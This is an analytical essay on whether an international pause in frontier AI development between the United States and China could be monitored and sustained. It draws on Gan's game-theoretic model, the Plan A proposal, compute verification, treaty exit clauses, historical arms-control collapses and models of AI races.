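The countries can also extend the pause by making it safer. Gan supposes that the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader, and that the agreement commits the follower to match the leader's rate and lets inspectors check this. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a three-year mutual pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional reduction to the 10% risk in the game raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 2.5 to about 2.6.

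That small change has a large effect because it affects both limits. A breakout becomes less tempting, so less monitoring is needed to deter it, and restraint becomes more valuable, so the countries will pay for more monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the pause can hold until month 25.5. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the pause still lasts longer than in the main example if the total cost rises by less than 27%.

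This result depends on using a percentage from a simulation in a game whose risks Gan invented. It still identifies a useful kind of treaty term. Safety research is usually the purpose of a pause in these proposals, and here it also gives both parties a reason to stay.

### What deterrence leaves open

With the weakest monitoring that still deters a breakout, an attempt would succeed 68% of the time. The pause holds because neither country wants to take that gamble, but a government that valued victory more than Gan assumes, or feared catastrophe less, might take it.

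To keep the chance of a successful breakout on the first day below 10%, the parties would need monitoring that produces 0.19 discoveries per month, about three and a half times the most that both would pay for. At that lower rate, a breakout on the first day would succeed 51% of the time.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to advance gets a payoff of 1.0 by advancing too. Pausing gets it 1.0 if inspectors discover the rival in time and 0.6 if they don't. As in the stag hunt, each country therefore has to trust the other enough to risk pausing.

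Gan does not calculate how much trust that is, but it can be worked out from the payoffs. Suppose the countries adopt the most monitoring that both will accept, which leaves them no better off under the agreement than racing. On the first day, the follower should comply if it is at least 36% sure that the leader will. It has to be 60% sure after 12 months, 92% sure after 18 months, and certain at month 18.9. With any realistic doubt between rivals, the pause would fail earlier than Gan's date.

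The game also assumes that a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day does overtake a leader that waits out the full three years. But the leader's research is much faster once it restarts, and it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower in this example therefore has little reason to cheat unless a temporary lead is useful in itself.

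The payoffs are the weakest part of the model. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and that the dates depend on the inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The game also fixes the leader's own response window at 12 months, assumes there are no false alarms and covers only one round of decisions. False alarms would make a pause harder to sustain, while regular renewals could make it easier because each country would have future cooperation to lose.

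### Can Plan A last five years?

Plan A, Gan's test case, is the most detailed public proposal for a pause between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026. Its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than if the two governments had not acted.

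The two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They declare their data centres and stop new training while they negotiate. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* suggests they would probably verify the halt by restricting chips to inference, which means running existing models. Training then resumes under Total Research Transparency, a regime in which frontier companies publish their algorithms. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts, the countries pause frontier development for five years.

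Gan's main examples cover a three-year pause. In a variant with slower AI progress, lengthening the pause to six years leaves the last workable month at about 19. Under the same equations, a five-year pause with half the original monitoring cost would hold until about month 37. Adding matched safety research, with the same one-third cut in risk, would extend this to about month 42. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much as in the main example for the pause to hold until the scheduled restart was so close that a breakout would be pointless.

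These figures are only a rough guide to Plan A, partly because Gan's pause begins earlier, when AI can automate the engineering of other AI systems. Gan also assumes that a follower runs its whole normal programme in secret, whereas Plan A predicts a far smaller hidden project. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In Gan's simple formula, cutting the follower's research compute to a quarter halves the speed of its own research and lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16.

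Publishing algorithms has the opposite effect because it speeds up diffusion to anyone working in secret, though it also helps each country see what the other is doing. In the same formula, doubling the rate of diffusion cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, accepts that hidden projects would get all published algorithms, but argues that the danger stays low if algorithms improve slowly and any hidden project is small.

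This is why Plan A encourages its parties to build more compute, even though more compute shortens the response window in Gan's model. Plan A argues that if AI has to improve somewhat during a slowdown, it is safer for the improvement to come from chips than from ideas, because inspectors can guard a data centre but can't take back a published algorithm. Extra compute also lets developers use safer methods that are less efficient.

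Critics call this stockpile "dry tinder" because a party that left the agreement could immediately redirect it to frontier development. One of them, Tom Davidson, objects that Plan A adds to the stockpile. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that a different version of the plan could restrict compute rather than algorithms and might be easier to enforce.

Plan A's solution is to make the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend them if the deal collapsed, so each would destroy its chips before the other seized them. This could limit the damage if a country left the deal openly, but it would help less against a breakout, which would rely on undeclared chips.

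As the world's compute grows, inspectors also have to account for a larger share of it, a problem that Gan's model leaves out. Suppose a million hidden chips are enough for a dangerous project. If the world has 100 million chips, inspectors have to account for 99% of them to rule the project out. If it has a billion, they have to account for 99.9%.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a hidden project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the parties to act, at around 20%. A co-author puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. These are personal judgements, but they imply that Plan A's supporters worry more about the agreement failing than about secret development. Gan's model connects the two dangers, because in it the agreement fails once deterring secret development becomes too expensive.

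### What inspectors can check

To verify a pause, inspectors have to confirm that known data centres are not training stronger models and find any large groups of undeclared chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI depends on it. Governments could track the movement of chips or require changes to chip design.

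Counting chips needs no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), international inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. But each government would have to let the inspectors in. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits but require more advanced technology.

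Scher and colleagues propose finding hidden chips by combining sales records, intelligence work, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Their treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. It would also forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²².

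Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simple domestic pause in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers. Auditors inside the companies could enforce it, although staff could still make existing models run more efficiently and prepare data for later training. The AI Futures Project expects verification between hostile states to require equipment that hosts cannot easily tamper with, such as taps on the network connections inside data centres. If that equipment is not ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips.

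The monitoring equipment is at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, gives a first outline design for experts to criticise on paper before anyone attacks a working version in a laboratory. According to the overview, checking totals, such as the compute used to train a model or the split between training and inference, will probably not be enough.

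Inspections can also expose secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their treaty. The only downside of monitoring in Gan's model is the resources it uses, but Gan acknowledges work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security. If governments also considered that threat, they would monitor less than the model predicts and the pause would end sooner.

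*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives rough estimates of this trade-off under three systems. Filtered transparency lets selected auditors see everything, but they are isolated and send out only agreed information. Algorithmic security isolates them almost completely.

| System | Capability progress that hidden projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the outside world |
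|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 7% | 0% |

Better technology could ease this choice. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research done now can reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns about it, although some uses of AI, such as in mobile weapons, would remain very hard to regulate in detail. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In Gan's model, such work is most valuable before a pause begins, because the cost of monitoring determines whether the countries can agree to one.

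## What happens when two or more parties leave

Monitoring deters secret development only if a discovery leads to a response. In Gan's model, a country responds to a rival's breakout by restarting its own frontier development, so both countries have left and the pause between them ends. If a country seems unwilling to restart, its rival has more reason to leave first.

### How one exit leads to another

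Suppose inspectors have just discovered that a rival is advancing. The country that has kept to the pause can restart or keep waiting. Restarting wins back a share of strategic control, but it costs money and adds to the danger, because a catastrophe is more likely when two countries race than when one does. Gan finds that restarting is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*₂) × χ*Z* > (*c* − *d*) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *Y*

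On the left, *Z* is the value of control, χ is the share of that value the country would win in a race, and *p*₂ is the chance of catastrophe when both race. On the right, *c* − *d* is the extra cost of developing rather than pausing, *p*₁ is the chance of catastrophe when only one country races, and *Y* is the value of survival apart from control. In the main example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The left side is larger, so restarting is better for the country than staying paused, and the threat to restart is credible.

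The margin is fairly narrow. With the other values unchanged, the threat would fail if control were worth less than about 2.7 times as much as survival, or if the chance of catastrophe in a two-way race were above 53%. A government that thought a race was more dangerous than that would keep waiting, and a rival that knew this could leave without fear of a response.

This problem arises in Gan's own simulation, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk the leader would not restart, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Until then, something other than the fear of a restart would have to hold the pause together. After that, at the original cost of monitoring, the pause can hold only until month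 10.4.

Lower risk doesn't solve the problem. When Gan lowers the chance that a race ends in catastrophe to 28%, the threat is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the countries would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1.

The prospect of the other country restarting AI development makes leaving the pause unattractive. But once one country has left, restarting is the better choice for the other, even though in the main example it raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. Each country responds sensibly, yet both end up in the race they had agreed to avoid. An open departure can set this off at once, since inspectors don't have to discover it first.

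The formulas of Roussel and colleagues also imply that a departure is much more likely to spread if the stronger state is the one that leaves. In their example with a capability gap of 0.2, the frontrunner keeps pausing after the follower leaves if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.35 times as bad as winning would be good. If the frontrunner leaves, the follower keeps pausing only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 16.4 times as bad. However, a paused state in this model can still win through careful development. Under a complete halt, a frontrunner that kept pausing after the follower left would be giving up its lead, so it would have more reason to leave too.

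### Fear of being second

A party may leave a pause it likes because it expects others to leave. Gan does not model countries racing to leave openly, but his payoffs can be extended to that case. Suppose the two countries reach a renewal date, and the first to leave gets 60% of control in the race that follows instead of half. Its payoff is then 1.24, while the country that restarts later gets 0.76. If both leave together, each gets 1.0.

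At the start of the pause, mutual restraint is worth 1.64 after monitoring costs, and a country should renew if it is at least 38% sure that its rival will. After 12 months, the pause is worth only 1.30, and the country needs to be at least 80% sure. From about month 13.6, leaving first is worth more than mutual restraint, so both countries leave, even though each would still prefer the pause to the race that results. Gan's own limit for the same pause is month 18.9. The 60% share is invented, but any advantage to leaving first would make the pause end sooner.

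Preparing to respond can make this fear worse. A country that keeps its training teams together and its data centres ready can restart quickly, which makes its threat to do so credible. But the same preparations would also help it leave first, and a nervous rival cannot be sure which it intends.

### A known end date

If a pause has a fixed end date, each party has a reason to leave slightly before the others. The same backward reasoning leads players to defect in a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round.

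Real AI development takes time, which weakens the argument near the end of a pause. In Gan's three-year pause, a follower that resumes development in the last few months cannot catch up before the scheduled restart, so it no longer has a motive to secretly try to overtake a paused rival. It still has a motive to prepare for the race that will follow, and parties that see each other preparing may decide to start early.

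The date also matters in domestic politics. Finke notes that anyone who wants to influence renewal, such as a company with money at stake, knows when to concentrate their efforts.

### Does a decisive prize rule out cooperation?

The usual explanation for why rivals cooperate is that they interact repeatedly. A party that cheats gains once and then loses the benefits of future cooperation. According to the folk theorem in game theory, the threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation that would fail in a single round, if players care enough about the future.

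Some opponents of a pause argue that superintelligence breaks this mechanism. At some level of capability, a developer's advantage might reinforce itself until no rival could compete. That would end the game, leaving nobody able to punish the winner. A developer might also cross this threshold in secret, whereas other countries would detect the use of a nuclear weapon within minutes. Each party would know that the others face the same temptation, so trust would break down even before anyone reached the threshold.

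Cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a game that is certain to end eventually, so the form of the argument that requires some chance of the game continuing forever is too strict. Suppose two countries repeatedly play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual restraint is worth 2 a round, cheating alone is worth 3 and mutual racing is worth 1. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, restraint is worth 20 in total on average, while cheating once and racing from then on is worth only 12. Restraint remains an equilibrium as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%.

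The objection is much stronger when the cheater can end the game by winning. If the winner's prize is worth 100 in the same example, cheating is worthwhile when the cheater has more than a 9% chance of winning before the rival responds, because future cooperation is worth too little to offset such a prize. Repetition alone would be a poor basis for a pause under these conditions.

But winning the prize may also be dangerous. If winning carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe worth −400, the average value of the prize falls from 100 to 25, and the cheater would need a 62% chance of winning in time to make cheating worthwhile. If the risk is 20%, the average value is zero and the cheater has no incentive to pursue the prize.

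*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a similar conflict between single rounds and the whole race. In every round, unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff than safe development, whatever the other player does. If both always play safe, each can expect a total of 59. If both always play unsafe, each can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping the accumulated risk. If that risk exceeds about 13%, both do better if both always play safe. A government that judged each month separately could therefore leave a pause that it would have kept if it had considered the whole race.

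Gan's game is a more direct answer to the objection. It has only one round, and a successful breakout is final, yet mutual restraint can still be an equilibrium. The prospect of a response before the breakout succeeds deters parties from attempting it. With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of discovering the breakout in time is enough to deter it.

The disagreement is then about whether inspectors can find a secret programme. Opponents argue that it could look exactly like permitted safety research, and that limits on chips would not stop someone from crossing the threshold with a better algorithm. If they are right, the response would come too late and Gan's mechanism would fail as well. But if the last steps require a large amount of hardware, inspectors could find it.

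The argument for racing sometimes adds that, since nobody knows how likely a rival is to cheat, each state should choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. This is supposed to favour racing because losing the prize would be such a large loss. But the same rule favours pausing if the larger loss is a catastrophe that a pause would have prevented.

### What exit clauses can do

Finke surveyed older treaties to see how they end. None specifies an achievement that would fulfil the treaty's purpose and release all the parties. Most of their provisions deal with a state that wants to leave before that point.

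| Treaty | Planned length | Notice required to leave | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until the end of 1936, then until a party ended it | 2 years | Japan's notice in 1934 ended it for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
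| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | None |
| START (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | None |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
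| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | None |

The notice periods follow the treaty texts. Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement, which would be shorter than most, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. Finke chose this length so that the parties could leave before an outsider finished a frontier data centre, although the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take twelve months. This reason for a short notice period would be weaker if the parties could reliably predict or prevent such construction.

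Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with no end date and a twelve-month notice period for withdrawal. They chose twelve months because they are more worried about a party that leaves to race, and they warn that others might follow it. During the notice period, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. If it tries anyway, the remaining parties may take protective action against it. The parties could also place important AI infrastructure in third countries, where it could be seized or destroyed if its owner left.

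This design tries to deter departures without letting the pause collapse when one happens. Gan has countries punish a departure by joining the race, whereas Scher and colleagues would have the remaining parties stop the country that left. That could work against a small state, but it is much less plausible against a nuclear power with its own chips, whose departure may matter most.

A long notice period gives the other parties more time to prepare, but a state that has to wait a year under inspection may prefer to break the agreement in secret. Finke makes a similar point about sovereignty, arguing that states become more likely to violate an agreement if it leaves them too little freedom to reconsider.

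Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, citing as one reason the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of five powers. The treaty is an odd example because Article XXIII allowed any one power to end it for all five after the initial term, as Japan did.

Parties are less tempted to leave if they can see how the restrictions will eventually be relaxed. Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing them by whether they track the real danger, whether the parties can verify them, whether they respect sovereignty and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but is not tied to safety. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is a better guide, but harder to establish. If the condition is that no serious AI incidents occur, someone could cause incidents to keep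 the restrictions in place.

Finke leaves the choice of condition to the new organisation that would work during the agreement's five-year term, because no good condition exists yet. This gives a party that dislikes the pause another way out. It could wait for the fifth year and refuse both the organisation's conditions and the two-year extension, without having to claim that extraordinary events justified its departure. Finke mentions a variation that would remove this veto by requiring approval from only some of the parties.

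### When one party can end the whole agreement

Heitzig (2026) concludes in *Does the grand coalition form?* that an agreement need not be fragile just because any member can cancel it. In his model, players repeatedly sign and cancel binding agreements. The agreements can be nested, so two countries might sign one together and later join a wider one as a bloc. Signing requires every member's consent. In one version, a single member can cancel an agreement, which also cancels any wider agreement built on it.

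Heitzig proves that if the players ever reach an agreement that includes everyone, they never dissolve it, however impatient they are and even if one member could end it alone.

The proof relies on what the players could have done before they signed. Suppose A and B have a pact, and then sign a wider one with C. If A would later prefer to cancel only the wider pact, it would not have signed, because cancelling returns it to the situation it was in before. If A would prefer to cancel its pact with B, which would also end the wider one, it could have done that before signing and reached the same result. A player who foresees this never signs an agreement it will want to leave.

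The theorem suggests that a right to leave is not enough to make a party use it. Something has to change after signing, or a party has to have misjudged the agreement from the start. This does not show that pauses are safe, because the theorem assumes that the players correctly anticipate what will happen and that the payoff from each arrangement stays the same. An AI pause would violate the second assumption, since growing stocks of chips change the payoffs even while everyone complies. Agreements in Heitzig's model are also binding while they last, so no party can break one in secret.

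Heitzig also assumes that cooperation among all the players produces the largest total benefit and that they can make side payments of any size to share it. Without such payments, he expects an existing agreement to last but finds it much harder to show that one will form. Even with them, he can prove that the players reach universal agreement in only some cases, such as when there are three players or when every player prefers every possible universal agreement to anything smaller. In other cases, the players might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements at random, and it is not known whether this can go on forever.

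Patience can make agreement harder to reach. If negotiators can meet again quickly, they lose little from each round of delay and can hold out for a better share. A pause that collapsed might therefore be hard to replace, even if all its former parties wanted a new one.

The model leaves out the case where one member withdraws and the rest continue. Older arms control agreements provide some evidence about that case.

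### Four cases of abandonment

| Agreement | First departure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | Soviet test, 1 September 1961 | US test two weeks later; British test in March 1962 |
| ABM Treaty and START II | US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, 13 June 2002 | Russia renounced START II the next day |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | US suspension, 2 February 2019 | Russia announced its own suspension the same day |
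| Anti-personnel landmine convention | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 27 December 2025 | Finland and Poland left within two months; about 160 parties remained |

**The nuclear test moratorium** was the closest of these to an informal pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections, while they negotiated a permanent ban. In December 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the American commitment would expire at the end of the month. The United States would then be free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did.

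France, which was not a party, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the three parties still refrained from testing for a year and a half. At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume. It tested the next day or soon after, and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year. The United States tested underground on 15 September but resumed atmospheric testing only in April 1962. All three parties had left within six months.

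The Soviet Union openly left the moratorium after secretly preparing to resume testing. In response, President Kennedy promised in a March 1962 broadcast "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". The delay before the United States resumed atmospheric tests shows how a party that stops can lose the ability to restart quickly. Even after the moratorium collapsed, the same three countries signed a treaty in August 1963 banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where compliance was easier to check.

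**The ABM Treaty** limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States gave notice in December 2001, saying it needed to defend itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and left six months later. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never entered into force. When Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000, it reserved the right to withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

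Each side had left an agreement within a day of the other, but no immediate arms race followed. President Putin called the American decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The two countries had already signed a new treaty in May 2002 to reduce their deployed warheads. American defences could not stop a large Russian attack, so Russia had years to respond. An AI developer might have only months to respond after a rival left a pause.

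**The INF Treaty** banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia also suspended its obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a missile the treaty would have prohibited.

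If the American accusation was correct, this was a breakout, after which both parties abandoned the treaty. The treaty ended about five years after the public accusation. Discovering a violation did not restore compliance, and the parties never agreed on what had happened. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

**The landmine convention**, in force since 1999, bans anti-personnel mines completely. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025, and all five had left by 20 February 2026. They said the threat from Russia had grown since its invasion of Ukraine. Article 20 requires six months' notice and prevents a country at war from completing its withdrawal until the war is over. Ukraine announced it was suspending the convention instead, although the text has no provision for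 suspension and several parties objected.

### Why the landmine convention survived

The number of parties is part of the explanation. An agreement between two parties ends when one leaves, but if five of about 166 leave, the rest can continue, as the remaining members of the whaling moratorium did after Japan left in 2019. But the number doesn't explain why the remaining parties wanted to continue.

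Russia accepted limits under the ABM and INF treaties because the United States did, so when the American limits ended, Russia lost most of what it received in return. The landmine convention works differently for most of its members. Mines kill civilians and make farmland unusable in the countries where armies lay them, so many governments have reasons to give them up whatever others do, and a Polish minefield on the Russian border does not threaten Mozambique or Peru.

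The departures nevertheless spread among countries in the same position. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving, and Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. All five countries feared Russia, which had never joined, and none was reacting to an attack by another party. An outsider can therefore cause several exits at once, even if no party has cheated.

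The convention's parties had also accepted from the start that Russia, China and the United States would not join. Those that stayed after 2025 were no more exposed to these powers than before. The evidence is still recent, and the convention could lose more members if other governments begin to feel as threatened as Poland does.

An AI pause that included many countries could probably survive the departure of those far from the frontier. If the United States or China left, the other would get little protection from the remaining members, however many there were, and its reasons for staying would matter much more. A government that stopped mainly because its rival had stopped would be in Russia's position after the INF Treaty, but one that believed its own development might cause a catastrophe would still have a reason to hold back.

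## How a few powerful opponents change the outcome

The United States and Russia had both accepted the treaties they later abandoned. A pause in AI development would also have opponents who never agreed to it, and companies that would have to obey it but want it to end. If the opposition is concentrated, a single actor may have enough chips, or enough influence over a government, to end the pause. But the parties also know exactly whom they have to watch and bargain with.

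### How opponents can undermine a pause

An outsider can keep developing frontier AI while the parties pause. It gets closer to them each month, and the date it would overtake them becomes a deadline for the pause. Other governments may then start their own programmes, because getting ahead is easiest while the leaders have stopped.

A company in a member country can press its government to abandon the pause by funding election campaigns, warning of lost jobs and tax revenue, or threatening to move abroad. If the government gives in, other parties may leave too.

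The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few actors with a lot at stake often defeat a much larger public. Suppose that ending a pause would be worth $10 billion to one company and would cost 300 million citizens $100 each, or $30 billion in total. The company has a reason to spend billions on ending the pause, but no citizen has a reason to spend more than $100 on saving it, and each can hope that others will do the work.

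The same reasoning applies to the opponents. If a successful campaign costs $3 billion, a company that would gain the whole $10 billion will pay for it alone. If six companies would each gain a sixth, or about $1.7 billion, none of them will pay for it alone. They would have to share the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay. Six companies can still organise far more easily than 300 million people, so splitting up an industry would weaken its lobbying without ending it.

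Opponents can also supply other outsiders, even without a frontier programme of their own. They might sell chips, rent out data centres over the internet, publish model weights, or hire researchers whom the pause has left without work. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, and a single company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

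### When one refusal is enough

An opponent is pivotal if its refusal alone makes others leave the pause or keeps them from joining. Whether an opponent is pivotal depends on its capacity, how long the pause is meant to last, and how much risk the parties will accept.

Suppose, using invented shares, that the parties hold 70% of the world's frontier computing capacity and have stopped. The other 30% belongs either to a single opponent or to six opponents with 5% each. Every opponent starts with the same capability gap and learns from the parties' work at the same rate.

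If research speed grows with the square root of capacity, as Gan assumes, the large opponent, with six times the capacity of each small one, does its own research about 2.4 (√6) times as fast. If the large opponent needs 12 months to catch up, Gan's catch-up formula gives about 18 months for each small one.

| Opponent's share of capacity | Own research speed | Months to catch up | Months without diffusion |
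|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.00 | 12.0 | 29.5 |
| 15% | 0.71 | 14.1 | 41.8 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 17.8 | 72.3 |

The large opponent has six times the capacity of a small one but needs only a third less time, because both get most of their early progress from diffusion. If the parties could stop their methods and models from leaking, they would delay the large opponent by about 18 months and each small one by more than 50 months.

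Suppose the parties plan to pause for 15 months and will leave if an outsider will overtake them before the end. Only the large opponent is pivotal, because it would catch up three months before the pause ends. No opponent would be pivotal in a ten-month pause, but any one of the small opponents would be in a two-year pause.

Six small opponents working separately catch up no sooner than one. If all six pooled all their chips and research, they would be as fast as the large opponent. Even three doing so would catch up within the 15 months. Whether small opponents can cooperate may therefore matter more than how many there are.

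The example is sensitive to the square-root assumption. If research speed grew in direct proportion to capacity, each small opponent would need about 24 months.

The parties could also do a small amount of capability research instead of staying stopped or racing. In Gan's main calibration, a leader that put 0.86% of its compute into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, would never lose its lead to a follower developing at full speed. The necessary share is proportional to the follower's capacity, so 0.14% would be enough against an opponent with a sixth as many chips. However, the lead could shrink almost to nothing, and the parties would no longer be pausing. They would also have to agree on who does the research.

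A country that refuses to join a pause undermines a short one less than a long one. In Gan's simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, which falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year and to 27% if the follower pauses too. The follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for longer, but a two-year pause by both countries cuts the risk to 7%.

Those figures are based on the assumption that the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists then removes the danger from the other country's programme. If the other country keeps going until it builds such AI too, the risk after a two-year mutual pause is still 79%. The parties would therefore need a way to deal with slower developers even after the pause ended.

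### Is one large opponent easier to deal with?

A large AI programme is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips are easy to find, and that intelligence agencies could probably locate those with about 10,000. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

This advantage is smaller than it seems when the opponents are already near the frontier. If the world's frontier capacity equalled ten million H100s, even a 5% share would equal 500,000. The parties could easily detect a programme of that size, but watching six would still take more work than watching one, particularly if the opponents split their chips among many small sites or moved them between countries.

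Bargaining with one opponent is simpler than bargaining with several but may be more expensive. Suppose a pause is worth $60 billion to the parties and $30 billion would compensate the opposition for joining. A single opponent that knows the pause depends on it can demand nearly the whole $60 billion. If there are six small opponents instead, and the pause could survive any one of them refusing, the parties can refuse to deal with whichever asks for too much. But if the pause needs all six, each has the same power as the single opponent, and negotiations could fail because their combined demands exceed what the parties will pay.

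The parties can agree more easily on sanctions against one outsider than against six, and six could help one another evade them. But a large opponent may have its own chip factories, customers who depend on it, and the means to retaliate.

### Does every extra party make a pause weaker?

If ten parties to a pause each have a 95% chance of complying, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 20 parties it is about 36%. These estimates could be wrong if one party's decision affects another's.

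This calculation is correct only if the parties decide independently, but each party's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. From the individual chances alone, we can conclude only that the pause has between a 50% and a 95% chance of staying complete. The chance is 95% if the same events would make all ten parties comply or all ten leave, and 50% if no two parties would ever leave in the same circumstances.

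Multiplying together each party's chance of staying also treats any departure as the end of the pause, but the landmine convention remained in force after five countries left. Adding a country far from the frontier of AI development hardly reduces the chance that the pivotal parties stay, and it may help by removing a place where developers could relocate.

Models of AI races differ on how the number of teams affects the outcome. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that each choose how many safety precautions to take. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the greater the chance of disaster.

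Two other quantities affect the result. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*)

or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five have an 80% chance. If all capabilities are public, the chance rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

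Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. Armstrong and colleagues still think the best way to reduce risk by changing the number of teams would usually be to encourage mergers. A merger might make a race safer, but if the merged team later refused to pause, the pause would face a larger opponent.

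Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors can be worse than many. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but the chance of a catastrophe depends on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player that is more careful than its rivals therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players choose the same level in any equilibrium where nobody randomises.

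In this model, that level depends only on the most reckless player, the one that values winning most, even when all the players are equally capable. Persuading the moderate players to be more cautious therefore does not change it.

Extra players help because a slight loosening is less likely to decide the contest when there are many rivals. For a catastrophe that costs 1 and a victory worth π to the most reckless player, the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to

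(*N* − 1)/*N*² × π/(1 + π/*N*)

where *N* is the number of players. If π is 0.1, the temptation is 43% lower with six players than with two. This depends on the player fearing catastrophe more than it values winning. If π is 10, the temptation is 25% higher with six players than with two.

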